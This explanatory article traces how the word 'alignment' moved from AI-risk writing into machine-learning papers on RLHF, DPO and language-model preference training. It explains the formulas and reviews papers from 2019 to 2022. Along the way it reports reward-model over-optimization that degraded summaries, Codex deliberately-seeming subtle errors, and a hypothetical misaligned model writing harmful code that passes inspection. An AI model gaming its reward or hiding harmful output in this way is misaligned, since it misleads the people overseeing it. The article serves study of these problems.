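# How academic machine learning adopted the word "alignment" through papers on RLHF and large language models

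## What "alignment" meant before 2020, and how preference training works

In artificial intelligence, alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. The term took hold in the mid-2010s among researchers who worried about machines more capable than people. From about 2020, machine-learning papers began to use it for the more practical task of training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on people's judgments of which of its answers are better. "Aligning language models with human preferences" became a stock phrase, and critics now say that much of the literature uses "alignment" to mean little more than this training.

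### The older senses

Most uses of "align" are unrelated to machines that have goals. Mechanics align wheels, and machine translation researchers align a sentence with its translation by linking each word to its counterpart. In "the black cat" and "le chat noir", the links for the last two words cross. When the linguistics blog Language Log (2025) discussed the word, one commenter traced the AI usage to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, or to someone in Yudkowsky's circle. A follow-up post, *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, agreed and pointed to a precedent in sociology, Randall Stokes and John Hewitt's "Aligning actions" (1976). The resemblance alone does not show that AI researchers borrowed the term from sociology, and the AI usage has a better documented start in 2014.

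That November Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, published a short essay on the risks of advanced AI. In the passages that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute quotes, he compares a highly capable machine to King Midas's wish, which gives you what you asked for, not what you want. His remedy was to build intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and he thought people would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among them.

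In another essay, for the website Edge, Russell argues that a machine's utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is) has to line up with what people value. AI researchers usually take this function as fixed and work on maximizing it, but getting better at that is not the same as making better decisions. A machine that maximizes paper clips may invent marvellous technology while turning the reachable universe into paper clips, but its decisions will still be stupid by any ordinary human standard. So the machine has to learn what people value, perhaps by watching them. A household robot would learn that its English owner values tea, for example, but it should not come to want tea itself.

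*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) formalized this mathematically. It defines value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the preferences, written θ, that determine it. In one example, the two make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human, a number between 0 and 1, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

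Suppose θ is 0.51. A human who thinks only of the first move makes two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that started with no idea of θ and takes this move at face value has reason to think that paperclips matter a good deal, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, the robot can infer that the two matter about equally and make the mixed batch, worth 50. The human therefore does best by teaching the robot, and value alignment in this sense is something the two achieve together. By 2018 a shorter version of the idea had appeared at one of the large machine-learning conferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a one-line definition, under which robots should "optimize for what people want".

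The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, had for years called its subject "Friendly AI". As Rob Bensinger of MIRI remembers it, the institute wanted a more neutral name because that one made the problem sound like it was only about instilling good values. In a 2020 forum thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Bensinger recalled that Russell had suggested "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it in public. MIRI's drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October of that year but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI released the finished agenda on 23 December and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The institute deliberately dropped "value" from "value alignment" because it regarded learning what people value as only part of the problem.

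This is one participant's recollection. Another contributor to the thread reports asking Russell at an event whether he coined the name, and says he denied it. Both accounts could be right, since Russell could have recommended the word without inventing it. The dated history in another thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces the public record back only as far as Russell's November essay.

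Bensinger also describes a misunderstanding that mattered more for what came later. In this account, Russell took "Friendly AI" to mean giving a machine good goals that defer to people. MIRI meant getting good behaviour by any means, including limiting a system's abilities or running it in a sealed computer. Both meanings carried over to "alignment". Bensinger cautions that Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda, skimmed this history and found that it did not quite match his own memory.

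Texts from the time support about half of this account. Russell's essays and the cooperative game are entirely about values and rewards, but MIRI's work fits less neatly. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This definition is based on goals and is close to Russell's, but their research programme is broader. They ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its designers give it, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. The largest group of open questions concerns reliability, including decision theory and how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, while value learning takes up about a page.

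Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked at OpenAI, deliberately narrowed the word. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and skill. If A believes that H likes apples and buys some, A is aligned even though H prefers oranges. Correcting the error would make A a better assistant but, for Christiano, no more aligned. Christiano granted that wider definitions were defensible and that this one was "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what counts as a machine's intention. He wanted a term that separated the problem of getting an AI to try to do what people want from the problem of working out what they want.

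Christiano's postscript broadly matches Bensinger's account but complicates it slightly. Christiano had first written of "the AI control problem", following Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and changed terms when others objected to "control". But Christiano had also used "the alignment problem" earlier to mean building systems that share human preferences and values, which is closer to Russell's sense. The competing definitions therefore did not divide neatly between camps, since Christiano had used two of them at different times. People now call the 2018 post's definition "intent alignment", though the post does not use that label. Christiano was using it by December 2021, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

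A system can be aligned under one of these definitions but not another. A system that tries to help its operator defraud a neighbour has intent alignment, because it is trying to do what the operator wants. It lacks value alignment, if that means acting in accordance with human values, which may differ from the operator's wishes. A hostile system that has been safely confined has neither kind of alignment, but on Bensinger's account of MIRI's usage, the work of confining it still counted as alignment research.

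The word spread anyway. According to the history in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, it took off in April 2018 with the first issue of a newsletter on AI alignment. The Alignment Forum, a website for the field, took the name that July. Wikipedia's editors adopted the term in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* appeared that October.

### How preference training works

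Preference training developed alongside these debates. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers first proposed modern reward models, the method's central component, as a tool for studying value alignment. Christiano also co-wrote Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models.

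Preference training starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, and the formulas below use its logarithm, the log-probability. A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives the example of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. The Allen Institute for AI trained Llama 3.1 further to make Tülu 3 405B, which named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

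Much of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning, also known as instruction tuning. Developers keep training the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with good answers, and they score only its predictions of the answers. Early recipes, such as the one for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used around 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic.

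An example shows the model one good answer, but not which of two passable answers is better or what to avoid. For many tasks, nobody can write down a rule for deciding these things either. So developers have the model produce several answers to the same prompt and ask people to choose among them. Ziegler and colleagues showed their labelers four continuations at a time. In early experiments they had asked for absolute scores, but people had trouble making fine numerical distinctions consistently.

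Choosing among options is also hard. On two of the tasks, continuing text with positive sentiment and summarizing posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. The researchers agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The "human preferences" in such data are the choices of particular people following particular instructions, and they contain a good deal of noise.

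The next step is the reward model, a model trained on these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. Usually it is a copy of the language model whose last layer puts out one number instead of a prediction of the next token. To connect scores with choices, developers borrow a formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

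Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible on average over the comparisons:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

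where $y_c$ is the answer the person chose, $y_r$ the one the person rejected, and log the natural logarithm.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Scores of 12 and 11 would produce the same figures, because only the difference between scores for the same prompt matters. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and both answers may be poor.

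With the reward model in hand, developers turn to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and shifts towards whatever earns more reward. The language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one by the name of proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself the process goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for text like the text it trained on, and a model chasing a high score will wander off into text that is not. Developers therefore charge a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

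$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts from $D$ and over the answers that $\pi$ itself writes. The average of the logarithm in the brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes this difference.

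In the same example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has added 2 to the log-probability of the answer that scored 2.0, making it about seven times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the answer now counts for 1.8. A larger $\beta$ would keep the model closer to where it began.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, combines human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. In an early test, Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to train GPT-2, a small model by later standards, to continue stories in a requested style. People preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. With 60,000 comparisons they trained it to summarize, and it learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source while skipping irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written reference summaries,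 but not to the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers, who had been told to penalize inaccuracy, were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. They also warned that when the same pool of labelers both trains and grades a model, a good grade shows that the model has fitted those people's judgments, but not that the judgments capture what anyone cares about.

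RLHF is laborious to run, because it involves training a second model and then an unstable loop between the two. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which its inventors published in May 2023, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It rests on a fact about the penalized objective above. For any reward $r$, one can write down the model $\pi^*$ that solves it exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

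$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to $x$ add up to 1. The best model, in other words, takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels. With the model in training put in place of $\pi^*$, the loss becomes

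$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

with all symbols as before. The shift in an answer's log-probability, times $\beta$, now does the work of the reward. Before any training the shifts are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 and that of the rejected one has fallen by 1, with $\beta$ still at 0.1. The bracket is then 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. The predicted preference is σ(0.3), or 0.57, and the loss is 0.55. To predict the choice with the 0.73 of the earlier example, the two shifts would have to lie 10 apart instead of 3.

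Lambert calls all such training on comparisons preference fine-tuning, whether it uses RLHF, DPO or a related method. It is now one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a base model after making it. Post-training also includes instruction tuning and, increasingly, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

### The broad and the narrow sense

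Both losses depend on which of two texts a person preferred and on the probabilities the model assigns to those texts. Neither includes a term for what the system is trying to do, which is all that Christiano's definition concerns. Preference fine-tuning may well produce a system that tries to help, as many people who use it hope, but a model that gave pleasing answers for some other reason would achieve the same loss. The copied summaries are a mild example of what the loss can fail to detect.

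In the broad sense, alignment means making an AI system, including future and more capable ones, pursue what people intend or value. This covers value alignment, intent alignment and most of MIRI's programme. In the narrow sense, it means fine-tuning a language model so that its outputs score well on human preference data. Song's 2026 survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, uses the narrow sense. Song still gives helpfulness, honesty and safety as the reasons for the work, but treats "alignment tuning" as a phase of post-training. Its formal goal is the KL-penalized objective, with an ideal reward function in place of the learned one.

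## How the first RLHF papers on language models used the word, 2019 to 2022

Six papers from OpenAI and Anthropic show how the word "alignment" entered work on language models. Ziegler and colleagues did not use it in 2019. By April 2022, researchers at Anthropic were using "an unaligned model" to mean one that had not had RLHF training. The papers can establish who wrote what and when, but not why other researchers copied them, because people seldom explain why they picked up a phrase.

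### OpenAI's papers, 2019 to 2021

Ziegler and colleagues never use "align" in any form in their own text. It appears only in their reference list, for example in the title of a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They knew the word, since Christiano, one of the eight authors, had published a definition of alignment the year before.

Ziegler and colleagues' own term was "AI safety". In their conclusion, they argued that training on human judgments matters for capability as well as safety. They said that imitating human examples does not correct the mistakes a model makes once it writes its own text, and that automatic measures of quality make poor rewards. For safety, they discussed future schemes for supervising machines on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.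 Such schemes require people and machines to communicate in language, so researchers need to know how to train language models on what people want. They presented their work as a step in that direction and called the results "mixed".

A year later, many of the same people published a follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), in which they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Neither the title nor the abstract contains "align", but the main text uses "align" or "misalign" nine times: four in the introduction, one in the results and four in the discussion.

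At first, these papers use the word in its ordinary English sense. Stiennon and colleagues write of a "misalignment" between the usual training objective, which is to make human-written text probable, and what they care about, which is good summaries. The objective penalizes an invented fact no more heavily than an unusual synonym. It also rewards a model for imitating bad human examples along with good ones.

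By the end of its introduction, "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also uses the word in its narrower sense. Stiennon and colleagues write that their methods were motivated in part by "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". They describe the mistakes of "misaligned summarization models" that make up facts as easy to spot and fairly harmless, but expect the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. This treats a program that gets a Reddit post wrong and a future machine that endangers people as having the same fault in different degrees. The paper does not remark on this shift from the broad sense towards the narrow one.

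Stiennon and colleagues are also loose about what a system should be aligned with. In the results it is "human preferences", while in the discussion it is the designer's intentions, then the designer's preferences, then human well-being, and finally what humans care about. These aims can conflict. The paper mentions YouTube recommendations that promote click-bait, which Stiennon and colleagues attribute to simple metrics that only roughly capture what the designer intends. But a designer might want people to watch as many videos as possible, and a system aligned with that preference could still be bad for its users.

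The "human preferences" in the experiment were meant to be the researchers' own. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", and they hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their agreement. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. For harder questions, where people disagree about what a model should do, Stiennon and colleagues thought researchers' labels were probably the wrong standard and that people from the affected groups should help set it.

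The training worked well by that standard. People preferred the summaries of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples.

Stiennon and colleagues still treated alignment as a goal that this kind of training could miss. They wrote that optimizing against the reward model "is supposed to make our policy align with human preferences" ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training), and in another experiment they tested whether it does. They trained a series of models against an early version of the reward model, each with a different strength of KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the models' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries.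 With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less even as the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually the predictions ran opposite to the labelers' choices.

The next paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public Python code, without preference training. A related model powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. A short subsection headed "Misalignment", in the discussion of broader impacts near the end of the paper, uses "align" or a related form nine times. The word does not appear in the title, abstract or introduction.

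Chen and colleagues give the example of a programmer whose code contains subtle mistakes. Codex may then suggest more code that looks good but is wrong, because it learned to produce text that resembles its training data. They call this an "alignment failure" because the model is not aligned with the user's intentions. They informally define a system as misaligned if it is "capable" of doing some task people want it to do but "chooses" not to. They call a system that lacks the ability "just incompetent".

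Chen and colleagues' definition is close to Christiano's from 2018, which also separated motive from skill. But Christiano's depends on what a system is trying to do, which nobody knew how to observe in Codex. Chen and colleagues put "capable" and "chooses" in quotation marks, and their definition requires only evidence that the model can do the task and a case in which it does not. People can get this evidence for an existing model, so they can apply the word "alignment" to it without settling whether it has intentions.

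In 2021, OpenAI's researchers expected the problem to grow. In their example it got worse as models got larger, which fits the definition, since a more capable model has more ability to leave unused. They also warned that a highly capable but misaligned model "trained on user approval" might write obscure code that looks fine even on careful inspection but does something harmful. Training on user approval is similar to RLHF, which their colleagues presented a year later as a way to align models.

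A few paragraphs later, under security, the Codex paper uses the phrase "vulnerable or misaligned code". The adjective now describes the text the system produces instead of the system itself. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarized research for people worried about advanced AI, made the paper its highlight.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

Several of the Codex authors, including Dario Amodei, had moved to the new company Anthropic by the time that paper appeared. In December 2021, Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the first of the six papers to have "alignment" in its title. Askell and colleagues chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as their criteria because the words are "simple and memorable" and seem to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI.

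The criteria are easy to remember but hard to apply. The paper calls them "subtle and ambiguous" and points out that they conflict when a user asks for help with something harmful. It also says an assistant should do more than obey. For example, an assistant asked how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level way of programming, might suggest a different approach.

An appendix contains a more ambitious definition. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it as saying that agent A is aligned with agent B if A's only desire is to see B's desires satisfied. In terms of preferences, the two are aligned when they rank all possible outcomes in the same order. This is a demanding version of alignment in the broad sense, because Christiano asked only that A try to do what H wants, while this definition allows A no other desire.

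The experiments measured much less than the definition in the appendix covers, which is what an agent desires. In one test, a model had to pick the better of two or more responses, and the researchers measured its accuracy. In another, hired workers in the United States talked with models and chose between replies, which yielded about 6,000 comparisons. Both tests concern which text is better, so a model could do well on them without having any desires.

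"Alignment" also did not yet imply training on preferences. Askell and colleagues report that a simple prompt, some text placed ahead of the user's question, significantly improved scores on their "alignment evaluations", so a model could become more aligned by this measure without any change to its parameters. They also compared ways of training on examples and rankings, including data from Reddit in which readers' votes showed which answers they liked. All of this counted as alignment research because of the criteria it aimed to meet, whatever method it used.

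### InstructGPT

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022. Fortune (2022) reported the release and illustrated the problem with GPT-3, the company's large base model. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might reply with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) followed in March. The title does not contain "alignment", but the abstract uses forms of "align" three times. Ouyang and colleagues write that large language models can produce text that is untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful, and that in this sense "these models are not aligned with their users". They present fine-tuning with human feedback as a way to align models with "user intent" and, in the closing sentence, "human intent".

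In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues call the usual language modeling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word of a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Stiennon and colleagues had explained the problem with summaries in similar terms. Ouyang and colleagues first define "aligned" as Leike's 2018 paper does, as acting in accordance with the user's intentions. In practice, they use a framework like that of Askell and colleagues, in which an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless.

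The InstructGPT researchers applied the full RLHF recipe to GPT-3, producing models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts and ranked answers from various models. Most of the prompts came from customers already using OpenAI's models.

Labelers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3B parameters, to those of the 175B GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175B parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's output about 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions, so part of GPT-3's disadvantage came from how it was prompted.

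Other results were mixed. On TruthfulQA, which uses questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks that required answers based only on a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not improve significantly on tests for social bias.

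When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, as one should expect of a model that has learned to follow instructions. This counts as a success for intent alignment but a failure for value alignment. "Helpful, honest and harmless" covers both ideas, so Ouyang and colleagues had to decide which to prioritize. They told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

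"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) says in its introduction that the procedure aligns GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, not to any broader notion of "human values". A discussion section titled "Who are we aligning to?" describes the groups that influenced the training. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about hard cases. OpenAI's customers contributed the prompts, but they do not represent everyone who might use the model or be affected by it. The paper explicitly says that it does not claim any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

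"Human intent" in the abstract is shorthand for something the body of the paper explains in detail, so anyone who read only the abstract would have learned the phrase without the qualification.

### "An unaligned model"

In April 2022 Anthropic applied RLHF to its own assistant. The paper that Bai and colleagues (2022) wrote about this work, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does not have "alignment" in its title, but its abstract calls the whole process "this alignment training", using a word that had named the goal to name the procedure.

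Models generally do better on a task when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Bai and colleagues write that one might hope a truly helpful model would do as well without examples as "an unaligned model" does with them. Here "unaligned" means not trained with RLHF, so the word describes how a model was trained and can be applied without testing how it behaves.

The same authors openly doubted how much the training had achieved. They had defined an aligned assistant "pragmatically", and they thought they were "just scratching the surface" of honesty. They worried that their techniques might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that would appear in subtler situations. They had some evidence of this, since the gender biases of their RLHF models correlated very strongly with those of the underlying language models.

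That doubt makes sense only if "aligned" means more than "trained with RLHF", because otherwise a model could not be aligned merely on the surface. Bai and colleagues therefore used both senses in one paper. The context usually makes clear which they mean, but phrases such as "alignment training" and "unaligned model" are ambiguous when quoted on their own.

### The "alignment tax"

The meaning of "alignment tax" changed in a similar way. Before these papers, people concerned about advanced AI used the term, as Christiano did in a 2019 talk, for everything a developer gave up by insisting on an aligned system when an unaligned one was available. The developer might spend more money, take longer or end up with a weaker system, and if the sacrifice was large, one under competitive pressure might choose the unaligned system.

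Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax on models trained to write Python. They added the prompt that had improved scores on their alignment evaluations and tested the models on HumanEval, 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues had written to evaluate Codex. The prompt imposed "little or no" alignment tax on the large models, which solved about as many problems with the prompt as without it.

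Ouyang and colleagues did find an alignment tax. After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including ones for reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the reinforcement learning reduced these losses but did not remove all of them. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the older worry that a tax gives people a reason to use models that are unaligned but more capable.

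Bai and colleagues found that small models performed worse after RLHF, but large ones did better than plain language models on virtually every test of capability. They called these gains alignment "bonuses".

These measurements are useful for seeing how a prompt or a round of fine-tuning affects a model's performance, but we learn much less from them about the tradeoff Christiano had in mind. A developer who finds that RLHF doesn't reduce performance, or even improves it, has learned that a more helpful assistant need not be worse at reading comprehension. We still don't know how much we would have to give up to make a far more capable machine pursue what people intend.

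### Who first called a model aligned?

Two years later, a post by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2024), *Defining alignment research*, prompted some of the people who had used "alignment" in its older sense to try to work out where the new usage came from. Ngo argued that alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, and that sorting research into the same two categories causes problems. In an early version of the post, he also conceded that the alignment community had caused some confusion by describing models as more or less "aligned".

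One LessWrong commenter objected to that concession. As they remembered it, the trend began with OpenAI and ChatGPT, and most senior alignment researchers had been reluctant to use the word for present-day models. Ngo accepted the point and removed the passage. Another commenter then mentioned the paper by Bai and colleagues, which came out seven months before ChatGPT. The first commenter wondered whether they had been thinking of InstructGPT, and the discussion settled on its release in January 2022 as the start of the trend. Someone also pointed to the "Misalignment" section of the July 2021 Codex paper, adding that it was probably not the first instance either.

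Stiennon and colleagues wrote of "misaligned summarization models" as early as 2020, and they meant models that already existed. Christiano led that team and co-wrote the paper, which fits a guess in the thread that he had contributed to this usage. The usage is also hard to blame on outsiders who had misunderstood the term, because at least one of the people who brought it into these papers had written a well-known definition of it.

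The commenter's memory still has some basis. Calling a model misaligned is a smaller claim than calling it aligned, because one clear failure is enough to support it. In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI's researchers made only the smaller claim about their models. Ouyang and colleagues went further in 2022, offering a method for aligning models and presenting the results as progress. Their claim was about a product that customers could use, and ChatGPT later brought the same kind of model to far more people. People who remember the usage as starting with ChatGPT may be remembering when they began to hear it often.

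The early OpenAI papers do not fit well with another, broader claim in Ngo's post, that the machine-learning community has mostly thought of alignment as making a model's behaviour match its training objective. Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, complained that the objective itself was wrong. They replaced it with a learned reward, which could also be wrong, as the experiment on over-optimization had shown.

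A more basic objection was that none of this was alignment. In a discussion titled *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, one participant expected that people outside companies like OpenAI and DeepMind would generally agree that getting GPT to understand and follow instructions better is capability work. The participant conceded that "AI alignment" had probably never referred only to threats to human existence, though on LessWrong it usually had.

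The Codex definition gives a way to examine this objection. By that definition, GPT-3 was misaligned if it could already do what users wanted but did something else, and training that drew out the ability made it more aligned. The InstructGPT results give some support to the idea that GPT-3 already had the ability. A few worked examples in the prompt made it noticeably better at following instructions, and such examples mostly draw on abilities a model already has. A 1.3B model also beat one a hundred times its size, which is hard to explain if the larger model lacked raw ability.

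But the objectors, unlike the Codex paper, used "alignment" to refer to what a very capable system would do with its abilities, and labelers' preferences among short answers are weak evidence about that. The two sides hardly disagreed on the narrower question of whether InstructGPT served its users better than GPT-3 did.

### How a later survey relabelled the 2019 paper

As "alignment" became the usual name for this work, some authors began to use it to describe earlier papers that had not used the word. In a table of "alignment criteria" for language models in their 2024 survey, Chua and colleagues write that Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper defined "technical alignment" as the similarity between the fine-tuned model and the pretrained one, and that it used the KL divergence between the two to measure alignment.

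"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (Ziegler et al., 2019) does not use the phrase "technical alignment", or the word "alignment" outside its references. It uses KL divergence to penalize the fine-tuned model for drifting from the starting model, which also helps keep the outputs varied. On the style tasks, labelers judge only whether a continuation is, say, positive and happy, and the penalty helps keep it coherent and on topic.

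Closeness to the pretrained model would also be a very strange measure of alignment. Before fine-tuning, the model is identical to the pretrained one, so the divergence is zero. GPT-2 would therefore count as perfectly aligned before anyone had expressed a preference, and each step towards what people asked for would tend to make it less aligned. In one experiment with an artificial reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that models allowed to move further from the starting point earned higher rewards, though their text became less natural. They treated the divergence as a setting to choose in advance, not as a measure of results. In the experiments with human labelers, they adjusted the penalty so that the divergence was 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 for descriptive ones (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). To evaluate the models, they asked people which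 text was better.

An accident they report illustrates the same point. During one training run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model still wrote fluent language but was trained to produce the text labelers would rate worst. Because the instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

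The survey's entry for Stiennon and colleagues is better supported. It gives their definition of technical alignment as matching the goal of fine-tuning to producing high-quality outputs, as judged by humans. "Technical alignment" is again the survey's phrase, but the idea comes from the passage on misaligned objectives in the 2020 introduction. Chua and colleagues also write in the same table that Stiennon and colleagues extended the 2019 work to longer texts, but the 2020 summaries were shorter, at under 48 tokens, while the 2019 models could use up to 75.

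The table's layout may have contributed to the error. It has one column for each paper's alignment criteria and another for its alignment method, so even a paper that proposed no criteria needed an entry. For Ziegler and colleagues, that entry was a formula from their paper that compares two models. A student who relies on the survey will believe that OpenAI's researchers defined alignment in 2019 as staying close to a base model, when they had written a paper about human preferences and called it a contribution to AI safety.

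## How "alignment" became the name of a training step, 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many more groups began to train language models on preferences and publish papers on how to do it. They still used "alignment" for a goal, but increasingly also for the stage of training meant to achieve it, and by 2024 for a class of loss functions.

### The stock opening sentence

Many of these papers begin by stressing the importance of aligning language models with human preferences, objectives or values. *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, calls alignment with human preferences "crucial". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues), a 2024 paper for the Association for Computational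 Linguistics, also uses "crucial" in its opening. So does *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues), from NeurIPS 2024, but its target is "human objectives". *PILAF*, a 2025 ICLR workshop paper, calls the task "paramount" and names "human values" as the target.

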